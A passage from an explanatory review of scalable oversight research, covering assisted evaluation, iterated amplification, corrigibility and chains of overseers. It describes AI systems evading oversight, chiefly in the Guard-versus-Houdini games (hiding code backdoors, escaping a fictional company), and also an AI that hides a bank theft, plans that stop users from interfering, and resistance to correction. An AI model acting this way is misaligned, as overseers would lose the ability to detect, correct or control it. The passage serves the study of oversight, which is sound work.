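A larger λ favours longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of λ would produce the best training data.

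In the human-AI teams, contractors edited CriticGPT's reviews, often deleting comments but seldom adding any. The edited reviews were far more thorough than those of contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the purely human ones. The teams combined thoroughness with accuracy better than CriticGPT did at any value of λ, so when Shi and colleagues describe the result as a failure to outperform the model alone, that is true only of thoroughness. People helped mainly by recognising when a reported bug wasn't real.

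Most of the code was short, whereas a bug in real software may be spread over many lines or files. The study also assumes that better reviews lead to better-trained models. OpenAI did not test this, because training one model with assisted reviews and another without them would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues call critiques only the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate.

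### Critiques of critiques

A second step might have people judge critiques instead of the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is easier. One person reads two answers to a question, writes a critique comparing them, and gives their own answer. The next person reads two such critiques along with the original answers and does the same. At a third level, someone compares two critiques of critiques.

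In the first experiments, people wrote all the answers and critiques. On school mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 66% for direct answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at the three levels of critique. On English reading questions, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%.

Part of this gain comes from extra work, since each third-level critique draws on six earlier contributions. If seven people had answered the mathematics question and voted, they would have been right 86% of the time. A vote among second-level critiques, with about the same total effort, reached 91%. With 64 questions per test, the final rise from 91% to 94% amounts to about two questions. The critiques seem to improve accuracy beyond what voting achieves, but by less than the full gain in raw scores.

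In the next experiment, an AI model wrote the answers and critiques, and people judged them. The tests were harder, and the models did better on them than people did alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the model's score in brackets where it did the same step.

| Test and model | Direct answer | First critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller Qwen model | 43.8 (46.1) | 53.1 (47.7) | 56.3 (50.8) | 54.7 |
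| Mathematics, larger Qwen model | 43.8 (63.3) | 68.8 (61.7) | 70.3 (64.1) | 65.6 |
| English, smaller Qwen model | 34.4 (52.3) | 59.4 (61.7) | 67.2 (64.8) | 64.1 |
| English, larger Qwen model | 34.4 (65.6) | 67.2 (65.6) | 64.1 (68.0) | 71.9 |

People who read the model's answers usually ended up more accurate than the model, even though they did worse alone. This is encouraging for recursive reward modelling. But in the English tests, they still did worse than the model at the first level with the smaller model and at the second level with the larger one. In three of the four rows, accuracy was also lower at the third level than at the second. So adding levels doesn't reliably make judging easier, at least when the critiques come from these models.

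The models gained little from judging their own work. When a Qwen model saw two correct answers, its critique reached the correct answer 98% of the time. This fell to 56% when one of the answers was wrong and to 1% when both were. These are older models, but the results show that a critic can look accurate by agreeing with what it reads.

### Experts who can rule out one answer

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can judge the whole answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

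Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different expert's field. The researchers pick an expert at random and ask whether the answer from that expert's field is correct. If the expert says yes, the researchers know the correct answer, and if the expert says no, they know one wrong answer.

An AI system that answers correctly never chooses an answer that an expert has ruled out. One that answers wrongly does so with a probability of 1/(K − 1), because the expert was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If q is the share of these questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out answer, its accuracy A is

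A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if there are four possible answers and a system avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

Ruling out one answer provides less information than naming the right one, so researchers need more of these labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, they need n(1 + (K − 2)/A) partial labels. In the example, about 386 partial labels would replace 100 ordinary ones.

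The formula estimates how often a system is right but doesn't show which of its answers are right. This estimate can still be enough to train on. Yin and colleagues used it to choose between designs for a system of AI agents, and the chosen designs performed better.

The method lets experts contribute without understanding the whole question, somewhat like workers in factored cognition. It requires a complete list of possible answers that divides cleanly between fields, and experts who are right when they rule an answer out. A disease that affects both the heart and the kidneys could be a problem because it doesn't fit within one field, and a task like planning a transit system has no list of possible answers.

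### When people should overrule the AI

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, a combination of the two could be more accurate than either alone. One way to combine them is routing, which uses the AI's answer for some questions and a person's for others. Another is to show the person the AI's work before they answer.

Routing worked well in a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which people and an AI model checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. The model checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those checks that agreed. It was more accurate than people overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to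 89.3%.

The researchers then tried ten kinds of help for the people checking those sentences. People who saw the model's verdict, reasoning and confidence relied on them too much. People who saw only search results and quotations used the evidence to make up their own minds, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But as people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the kinds of help that pointed to a verdict made them less accurate.

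Two studies in 2026 extended this work to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from nine sources, including science exams, long stories and tests for deception by AI systems. Shi and colleagues focused on safety-related tasks. The table compares the results of routing. The last column shows the results for an ideal router, which picks the correct answer whenever either the people or the AI gave one.

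| Study | People alone | AI alone | Routing by confidence | Ideal routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% | not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 62.5% | 65.3% | no gain on average | 78.0% |

In both 2026 studies, people could have corrected many of the AI's mistakes if a router had sent them the right cases. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and other settings. Even with the best routing rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

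Routing relies on an AI model's confidence, which is a poor guide to its mistakes. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would state higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routing also leaves confident mistakes to the AI, and those may be the most important to catch.

Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about, with a short explanation of each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

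Shi and colleagues offered people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence. This time people with AI help were right 61.7% of the time, slightly below people without help and 3.6 percentage points below Sonnet alone. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In a test of spotting lies by AI systems, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was correct, people who chose from the list picked the correct answer only 11% of the time.

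Besides lacking random assignment, the comparison probably made Sonnet's help look worse, because on some factual questions Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping people. Still, the same pattern appeared where web search wasn't involved. People recognised 81.2% of AI agents' unsafe plans when they saw Sonnet's suggestions, compared with 89.7% without help.

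Xu and colleagues found that splitting questions into subtasks, as Shi and colleagues did with Gemini, helped on some tasks. Accuracy on the hard questions rose by 25 points for long stories and 10 points for factual questions, but didn't change in any of the three deception tests. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. The evaluation therefore left out the aspect that mattered, as in the example of the fantasy novel that nobody checks for originality.

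These results suggest that the limit is less the quality of people's judgement than how designers use it. People's mistakes overlapped less with the AI's than another model's mistakes did, so their judgement was still useful. But people lose that advantage if the help leads them to repeat the AI's mistakes.

### What laboratories have said they rely on

OpenAI made assisted evaluation part of its official strategy. Its 2022 plan, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu, had three parts: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. In 2023, the company set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and it planned to use AI systems to help evaluate others on tasks that people find hard to judge. OpenAI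 dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The team's scalable oversight group produced the CriticGPT paper, which came out soon afterwards.

Amplified oversight is Google DeepMind's term for using AI to help people supervise systems that may surpass them. Jain and colleagues explain that the alternative term, "scalable oversight", can also mean checking a very large number of outputs. DeepMind's 2025 plan for the safety of highly capable AI, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, relies on amplified oversight to help train an aligned model. The plan also includes monitoring and access restrictions to limit the harm if the model turns out to be misaligned anyway.

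Jain and colleagues think amplified oversight is fundamentally a problem of how people interact with computers, and that alignment researchers should work more closely with specialists in that field. Rishub Jain, who has since left DeepMind, also led both 2026 studies, so the evidence on routing and help comes largely from one line of research. Shi and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still think it is feasible for human-AI teams to beat both the people and the AI working alone. They suggest having people record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and testing new kinds of help on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence.

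## Whether a system of well-meaning parts stays well-meaning

Experiments on assisted evaluation test whether assistance makes people's judgements more accurate. Both proposals also assume that if everyone in a tree of people and assistants is trying to help, the tree as a whole will help too. Yudkowsky's main objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* is that this doesn't follow.

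### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Yudkowsky's argument borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room with a huge set of rules for handling Chinese characters. By following the rules on paper, the person writes fluent replies to Chinese messages without understanding them. Searle argued that because nothing in the room understands Chinese, the room doesn't either. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole can understand Chinese although the person can't. If so, a whole can differ from its parts and may lack their good intentions, just as the person inside can't make the room's restaurant order reflect their own tastes.

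Christiano once told Yudkowsky what the tree would look like before distillation: people who each live for a single day pass around other people's phone numbers, and nobody sees the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

The objection assumes that people's aims guide their actions only as far as they understand what they are doing. An honest clerk will refuse to forge a signature, but can't refuse to take part in a fraud that doesn't show on any single page. Yudkowsky adds that letting people break the rules whenever they thought it right wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when breaking them would do any good.

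One commenter pointed out that companies also produce things that no employee fully understands, yet most companies are only moderately misaligned. The commenter attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole, even if they rely on managers for the details. The person at the top of an HCH tree may understand a city's transport plan this well, but probably not a result that takes years of study to follow.

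### A test case from mathematics

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that his system couldn't do. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower its errors, and most methods use only the gradient g, which gives the slope in every direction. Knowing the curvature as well allows better steps. But the table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has n² entries for n parameters, which comes to a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table down. It only needs the product of the Hessian H and a chosen direction v, which it can estimate from two gradients:

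Hv ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

where ε is a small number.

In the test, each person starts the day knowing only arithmetic, can reach algebra by the evening, and is then gone. Yudkowsky admitted that his example was out of date because nobody used the method any more. He picked it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use it in a design, the way a teacher can explain second derivatives as acceleration. Someone without calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a comparison.

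He saw two ways the tree might still succeed, and thought both were bad. The people might carry out, one symbol at a time, a program for an AI that none of them understands, so their good intentions would have no effect on the AI. Or the tree might be so large that it amounts to a search for whatever the people approve of. He expected that a search much cleverer than the people would find answers that manipulate them.

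Another commenter thought the outcome depends on how long each person has to work. A very large number of scientists with a week each could plausibly make any kind of intellectual progress, because a week is long enough to absorb what others have found and add to it. But ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't replace one scientist working for a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine that nobody understood.

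Christiano replied that a group can hold knowledge that no member holds. One person could represent a constraint A, another a constraint B, and a third could reason about "the theory that satisfies both A and B" without unpacking either. He claimed that people can distribute anything they can formalise, including calculus, and that intuition mainly gets them to the same conclusions faster. If so, the result depends mostly on the procedure connecting the small steps and very little on the character of the people carrying them out. A third commenter therefore complained that the scheme passes the alignment problem on to whoever designs the procedure, and that designing it seems just as hard.

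In 2018, Christiano expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could learn to split tasks like the Hessian-free example without acting as transistors. Two years later, he told a reader that progress had been much slower than he had hoped. By then the work concerned physics questions, which he considered easier.

### Where bad aims come from

Christiano argues that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures and isn't something that "magically happens", though he never claimed that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. A group of helpful but confused people will make many mistakes, but these won't all serve one harmful goal unless something selects for mistakes that do. He therefore plans to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat.

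A critic found it naive to think that anyone could remove such pressures, since even ordinary employees don't reliably act in their employer's interest. Christiano answered that removing them was a goal, not something he had achieved. He also thought employees a poor comparison, because evolution has given them aims of their own. He named three pressures that might arise in a tree:

- People may deliberately run powerful searches to keep up with competitors, and may not be able to control what the searches find.
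- Ideas that are good at spreading may win out over ideas that are good.
- A copy may occasionally start planning something harmful, either at random or because of a particular situation.

Steps that look harmless can also produce harmful optimisation. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives an example in which someone first asks, "What does the user want?" and then, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The first answer will be slightly wrong, so answering the second question means searching for the behaviour that scores highest by a wrong standard. That behaviour might include preventing the user from interfering.

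When Dai asked what the person should do instead, Christiano suggested asking what to do given a best guess about the user's values. This treats the values as a guess about someone who can still be consulted, and leaves room to find out more or to reject a plan because it takes control away from the user.

So the people in the tree have to recognise which kinds of question start a harmful search, as well as being sensible and well-meaning. Christiano thought that a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but that realistically it would require progress in theory. His reply describes what could go wrong more precisely than Yudkowsky's premise does, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a tree that avoids these failures.

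### How persuasive messages travel upwards

Wentworth, who doubts HCH partly because organisations work so badly, also described how the second of these pressures might operate. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores their question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know X, and gives an argument for this. If the argument is gripping enough, each reader passes it on. Only the most gripping messages get passed on many times, but an exponentially large tree produces an enormous number of candidates.

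The tree with ten levels and ten questions per person shows how strong this selection could be. It has a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them writes such a message, there are 1,000 messages to begin with. Each message has to pass through eight people before it reaches the person at the top. If each of them passes it on with probability p, the expected number that reach the top is 1,000 × p⁸.

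| Chance that each reader passes the message on | Messages that reach the top |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 430 |

A message that convinces nine in ten readers is over a hundred times more likely to reach the top than one that convinces half of them, even if nobody in the tree intends this. The calculation assumes that readers decide independently, and it applies to true messages as well. Each level improves what reaches the top if readers find correct answers more convincing, but makes it worse if they respond more to urgency or confidence.

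A rule that answers must stick to the question would stop the crudest messages. But Wentworth also expects that people will tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, more by reflex than on purpose, and that answers without such evidence will spread further. Judges in Ought's film-review study tended to believe what they read, but the study's trees had at most two levels, too few to show whether the effect builds up over more levels.

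Shah accepted that this kind of selection could become a major problem for schemes that split up work, but he didn't think evidence from real organisations showed that it was enough by itself to make teams useless.

One suggested remedy is to put the people in a laboratory where they can test a large share of the subquestions by experiment. Wentworth said this would make him a lot more optimistic. A failed experiment stops a false claim however persuasive it is, but only if people run the experiment, and he expected that they would also tend to avoid tests that might prove them wrong. Without experiments, he thought copies of himself would have to spend much of their effort on staying in touch with reality. He didn't consider this hopeless, because what people already know contains far more evidence than any one experiment.

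He also thought his own copies would watch out for such messages. But he distrusted this thought, since most people probably believe a society of their own copies would avoid the usual failures. Experiments are also least available for the tasks where the proposals most need them, which are those whose results take years to appear.

### Showing each person less

A harmful message can't spread if nobody ever reads enough of it for it to work. Christiano developed this idea, which he calls security amplification. He contrasts it with protection against random failure. On one day in a million, he writes, he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies of him can guard against that by voting. If three copies fail independently at that rate, two or more will fail on the same day about three days in a trillion. But voting doesn't protect against a clever argument that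 would persuade any copy to sabotage the work, because the same argument would persuade all three.

He calls a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating an attack. Security amplification combines people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The idea is to split every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. To define "simple", he imagines picking questions at random by some sensible strategy. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking the question Q, its complexity is

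k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Rare questions are therefore complex. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the level at which people can't split questions any further. If k₀ is below k_A, the group can split any dangerous question into safe pieces, so the simplest attack on the group is more complex than the simplest attack on one person. Building groups out of groups should raise the complexity of the simplest attack further, until no attack is simple enough for anyone to find.

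This works only if the pieces really are simpler. Half of the time, Christiano's imagined strategy picks a question and then one of its N subquestions. If the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on all lead to the same subquestion Q′, then

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

For example, someone may ask when an event happened either to learn whether it caused the Great Depression or to learn whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If a question is split into N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than the original as long as the original accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the questions that lead to that subquestion. With 16 subquestions, that is 1 in 32, so a person who sees the subquestion must not be able to guess the original with any confidence. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition of complexity but expected that researchers could find a better one.

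The condition also makes Yudkowsky's objection harder to answer. Security improves as people know less about what their work is for, but if people's aims guide only what they understand, their good intentions then guide less of that work.

Christiano estimated how small the pieces would have to be by working out how many questions a team could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce 2 million. Looking for attacks deliberately might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as writing questions at random, so it seems feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contains no attack on a careful person, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word messages and more than 10³⁰ eight-word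 messages.

Researchers call this low-bandwidth oversight because each person handles only inputs from a small fixed set. In high-bandwidth oversight, a person can read as much as their time allows. With low bandwidth, developers could in principle record the person's response to every possible input and replace the person with the resulting table.

Christiano illustrated the method with someone who fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". In the restricted tree, no copy of that person reads the whole sentence containing the phrase. One copy sees one word, another sees the next, and further copies handle messages such as "the assertion that [x] has the property [y]", while others hold the contents of the brackets. To cause a failure, an attacker would have to get the tree to reassemble the phrase. Copies can check arguments the same way, by asking whether a conclusion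 [x] follows from premises [a] and [b]. Christiano later added that this procedure couldn't work by itself, though he still found the general approach plausible.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues observed both the benefit and the cost in mild form. Answering subquestions separately made their model harder to mislead with a hint, but less accurate without one. Their subquestions were ordinary sentences, far larger than the pieces Christiano has in mind.

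### What the person can no longer do

Christiano accepts that people lose abilities when they see so little. Dai had given him the example of translation. A translator has learned from many examples how to turn French sentences into English, but can't explain all of this knowledge and can use it only by reading a sentence. If no one may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and have to look words up in a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

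He hoped that some lost abilities could be rebuilt from small steps. He tried a game in which two players disagree about what a picture shows. One player might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then support this by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees at the tip of the left ear, and so on until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. He believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Dai replied that this works only when people can explain the difference. Most of us can tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how.

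Dai's deeper worry was that trustworthiness might depend on the same kind of knowledge. Christiano wants the system to be corrigible, meaning that it helps people understand, correct and switch it off. To split up a request corrigibly, someone has to work out what the user means, anticipate their objections, and balance the request against the user's other values and control over the outcome. Dai doubted that people could write down how they do this. An overseer who sees only fragments would take requests too literally, and often wouldn't notice that a sentence had a second meaning.

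For translation, Christiano answered that the system could relearn French from outside sources. Dai saw two problems with applying this here. First, if the restricted overseers contribute almost nothing, it isn't clear why developers should involve them instead of training a model directly on those sources. Second, the system would have to learn from people outside the tree, which brings back the original problem. Long exchanges might corrupt those people, and short ones would leave out the knowledge the system needs.

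Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigibility". Dai imagined an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano counted this as a lack of competence, not of corrigibility. In his view, it would be a failure of corrigibility if the AI hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He thought a reasonably competent system could avoid the mistake, and that people could recover if it happened. Dai accepted that he had misread the term, but still asked whether an impoverished overseer could ever learn enough about people to be useful.

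Christiano hopes that a small set of simple questions forms a core for reasoning, from which a large enough tree can rebuild everything else, including a good understanding of users. He thought that if amplification works well, it would be equally likely to use a core that researchers understand or a messier one learned from people. Dai asked why anyone would still need people if researchers could spell out such a core. Christiano replied that the resulting program might be exponentially slow, and that iterated amplification could turn it into a competitive system. On that account, the scheme's safety depends much more on the researchers who design the core than on the good judgement of the person it imitates.

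### Whether corrigibility repairs itself

Even if people can't prevent every error in a system's values, the system might correct errors as it grows. Christiano argues this in his June 2017 post *Corrigibility*. An agent with slightly wrong values would normally build successors that share them, but a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's values. Even if it knows those values only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want the approximation to improve. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than a balance beam, because small missteps lead back to the path.

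He applies the same reasoning to amplification. The values of a growing group may drift, but unless the drift is large enough to destroy corrigibility, the group will keep trying to notice and correct it. As a simple model, suppose that each round adds an error d and that the group removes a share c of the error it already has:

eₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)eₙ + d

If each round adds d units of error and the group removes a fraction c of the existing error, the total settles at d/c instead of growing without end. For example, if each round adds 1 unit and the group removes a tenth, the error levels off at 10. Once the error passes some threshold, however, the group is no longer motivated to correct itself, so c falls to zero and the error grows with every round. The argument works only if d/c stays below that threshold.

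Christiano thinks corrigibility is an easier target than human values as a whole, because you don't need a detailed model of someone to predict that they don't want to be lied to. In a comment in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, he reduces the case to three claims. If people want a corrigible agent, an agent that tries to do what they want will try to be corrigible. If corrigibility is easy, the agent will probably succeed. And corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome.

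Yudkowsky disputes that deference is easy to train. He expects it to run against how capable minds naturally work, which would make training on labelled examples unlikely to produce it. One commenter compared the task to training a system to believe that 51 is a prime number while it stays good at everything else. The false belief would keep interfering with the system's other reasoning, and the system would be under constant pressure to drop it.

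Another critic asked how a system would know which changes would make it more corrigible. The argument would be convincing if developers could measure corrigibility perfectly and train against every lapse. But much of corrigibility concerns an agent's motives, which nobody can measure reliably. In the simple model, c depends on how many errors the group can detect, and those may not include the ones that matter.

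Christiano called his own argument informal and not quite right, and conceded that some small changes to a well-meaning mind would stop it from being well-meaning. He also agreed with a more general objection from Yudkowsky, that any safe way to amplify could probably also produce a safe but very expensive AI directly. Christiano called this a great reason to expect safe amplification to be hard.

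Later work treats corrigibility separately from the tree. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a post of March 2026, distinguishes two foundations of Christiano's programme: the intuition that developers could build agents that do only what their supervisors would approve of, and the algorithms that were supposed to produce those agents. A reader can reject the algorithms and still think the agents are worth building.

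*Corrigibility Transformation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, notes that earlier research had not specified a goal that was both corrigible and competitive. It gives a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance, using predictions of the reward an agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward. This addresses an agent's incentive to resist correction. In Christiano's example of the two innocent questions, however, neither person resists correction, and the harmful plan comes from the combination of their answers.

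## How errors and unwanted aims pass from one round to the next

Christiano's two innocent questions go wrong within a single round, but a fault can also carry over from one round to the next, because each round of iterated amplification trains on answers that the previous model helped to produce.

### How small errors add up

Suppose H needs two correct answers from X to answer a question, and distillation adds new errors at a rate δ in each round. If e_d is the share of wrong answers after d rounds, then roughly

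e_d = 2e_{d−1} + δ

If there are no errors at the start, this gives

e_d = (2^d − 1)δ

With δ at 0.1%, the error rate is 3.1% after five rounds. After ten, the formula gives over 100%, because it counts an answer with several errors more than once. The actual share of wrong answers would be about 64%. These figures assume that every wrong subanswer makes the final answer wrong, which isn't always true. In the 2018 shortest-path task, for example, the program could check X's suggestions against real links.

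H could also put each subquestion to three copies of X and take the majority answer. This is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If they err independently, that happens with a probability of

3e² − 2e³ ≈ 3e²

so an error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%. As long as δ is below about 4%, voting then removes errors faster than splitting multiplies them.

But copies of X have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will often mislead all of them. Voting can't remove these shared errors. The table shows what happens with two subquestions per question and a δ of 0.1%.

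| How H gets each subanswer | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.1% | 3.1% | 64% |
| Three copies, three-quarters of errors shared | 0.1% | 1.3% | 11% |
| Three copies, half of errors shared | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Three copies, a quarter of errors shared | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Three copies, no errors shared | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Errors keep growing if the copies share at least half of their errors when there are two subquestions, or at least a tenth when there are ten. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect a large share. It warns that AI systems doing alignment research may make more correlated mistakes than human researchers, because the systems share weights, data and training.

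### Voting when there are many good answers

In 2016, Christiano proposed a form of voting that he called reliability amplification. He was concerned about a model that usually tries to help but has a small probability of working against its users. A group of ten such models is almost ten times as likely to contain a bad one, so each round of amplification makes failure more likely unless something reduces the risk.

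In his procedure, three copies of the model talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the system picks at random from those with the most votes. The procedure fails if two copies are malicious, which happens only about 3ε² of the time. If only one is malicious, the result depends on whether the other two can recognise good proposals better than chance.

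Ordinary computers can correct errors by voting because all working copies get the same result. But an open-ended question may have many good answers, so working copies of a model may give different ones. Christiano imagines a model that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't agree on which answers are good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%.

Plans with several steps are harder still, because each copy may have its own sensible plan, and once the group takes the first step of one, the other copies may not know how to continue it. The copies would have to develop a plan that any of them could continue. They would also need roughly equal abilities, since a malicious copy much cleverer than the others could sway the vote.

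Christiano expected the procedure to make a system more reliable but less capable, because all the discussion leaves less time for the question itself. Ordinary amplification does the opposite, so he hoped that alternating the two would improve both reliability and capability. He considered this plausible but not certain, and thought that if it didn't work, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

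Training on approval gives some protection without any voting. If an overseer makes random mistakes in 1% of ratings, the average reward for each action hardly changes, so the model still learns to avoid very bad actions. But if the overseer always overrates the same kind of bad action, the model will learn to take it.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can work extremely well when every step has one correct answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, language models working alone did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely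 with more.

Meyerson and colleagues turned each move into a separate task for a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The model received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the last move, and returned the next move and the new positions. For each step, the system collected answers until one led every other answer by k votes.

Let p be the probability that the model gets a step right. In the worst case, all its wrong answers are the same, and the probability of getting all s steps right is

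P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If the model gets one step in a thousand wrong, it has practically no chance of finishing with k = 1. The chance rises to about 35% with k = 2 and to 99.9% with k = 3. The system used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and most of them seemed to be. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them greatly reduced the number of steps on which the first two answers were both wrong.

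The model also didn't have to find the strategy it was carrying out. Meyerson and colleagues expect steps that require insight to be more open-ended, perhaps with some uncertainty that voting can't remove. On a question like a city's transport plan, voting would only show which opinion the model gives most often.

### Chains of overseers

Voting also helps little if the model is deliberately trying to get past its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed in that situation in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They considered chains in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

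They had language models play four games between a Guard, who acts as the overseer, and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. They rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The researchers then measured how skill in each game rises with general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. From this they calculated how often a chain would hold if the final model's general rating were 400 points above that of the first Guard.

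| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Go unnoticed as the one killer among villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide harmful behaviour in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is hardly better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

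These estimates use the best number of steps for each game. Adding steps makes each opponent easier to beat, but all the steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. For example, suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over an equally intelligent Houdini, and both improve at the same rate as they become more intelligent. Overseeing a model 400 points more intelligent in one step then works 50% of the time. With two smaller steps, each works 76% of the time, so the chain works 58% of the time. With four, each works 85% of the time, but the chain works only 52% of the time. Longer chains help only if the game favours the overseer. If the Guard has no advantage, one step works 9% of the time and two steps work only 6% of the time.

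Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from single games, assuming that the steps are independent, and did not run any chains. They had also instructed the models playing Houdini to misbehave. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because their programs worked, and their backdoors were no harder to spot. Developers can also examine a model many times before they trust it, which would improve the odds. But catching a model's backdoor doesn't make that model a trustworthy overseer for the next one.

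### Getting X and only X

An overseer can also approve a model that does its task well but does something harmful at the same time. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem and explains it in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* with the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can easily test whether the program solves cubes and how many moves it needs, but it is much harder to make sure that it does nothing else. For example, it might also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals, which no test on cubes would reveal.

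If developers could imitate a trustworthy person exactly, they would avoid this problem, because the imitation would have only that person's properties. Yudkowsky said this was why he remained excited about Christiano's work, but he doubted that developers could get close enough to an exact imitation. He thought that a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower would probably be safe, but that a model that people merely couldn't tell apart from Christiano might have any harmful property that people can't detect.

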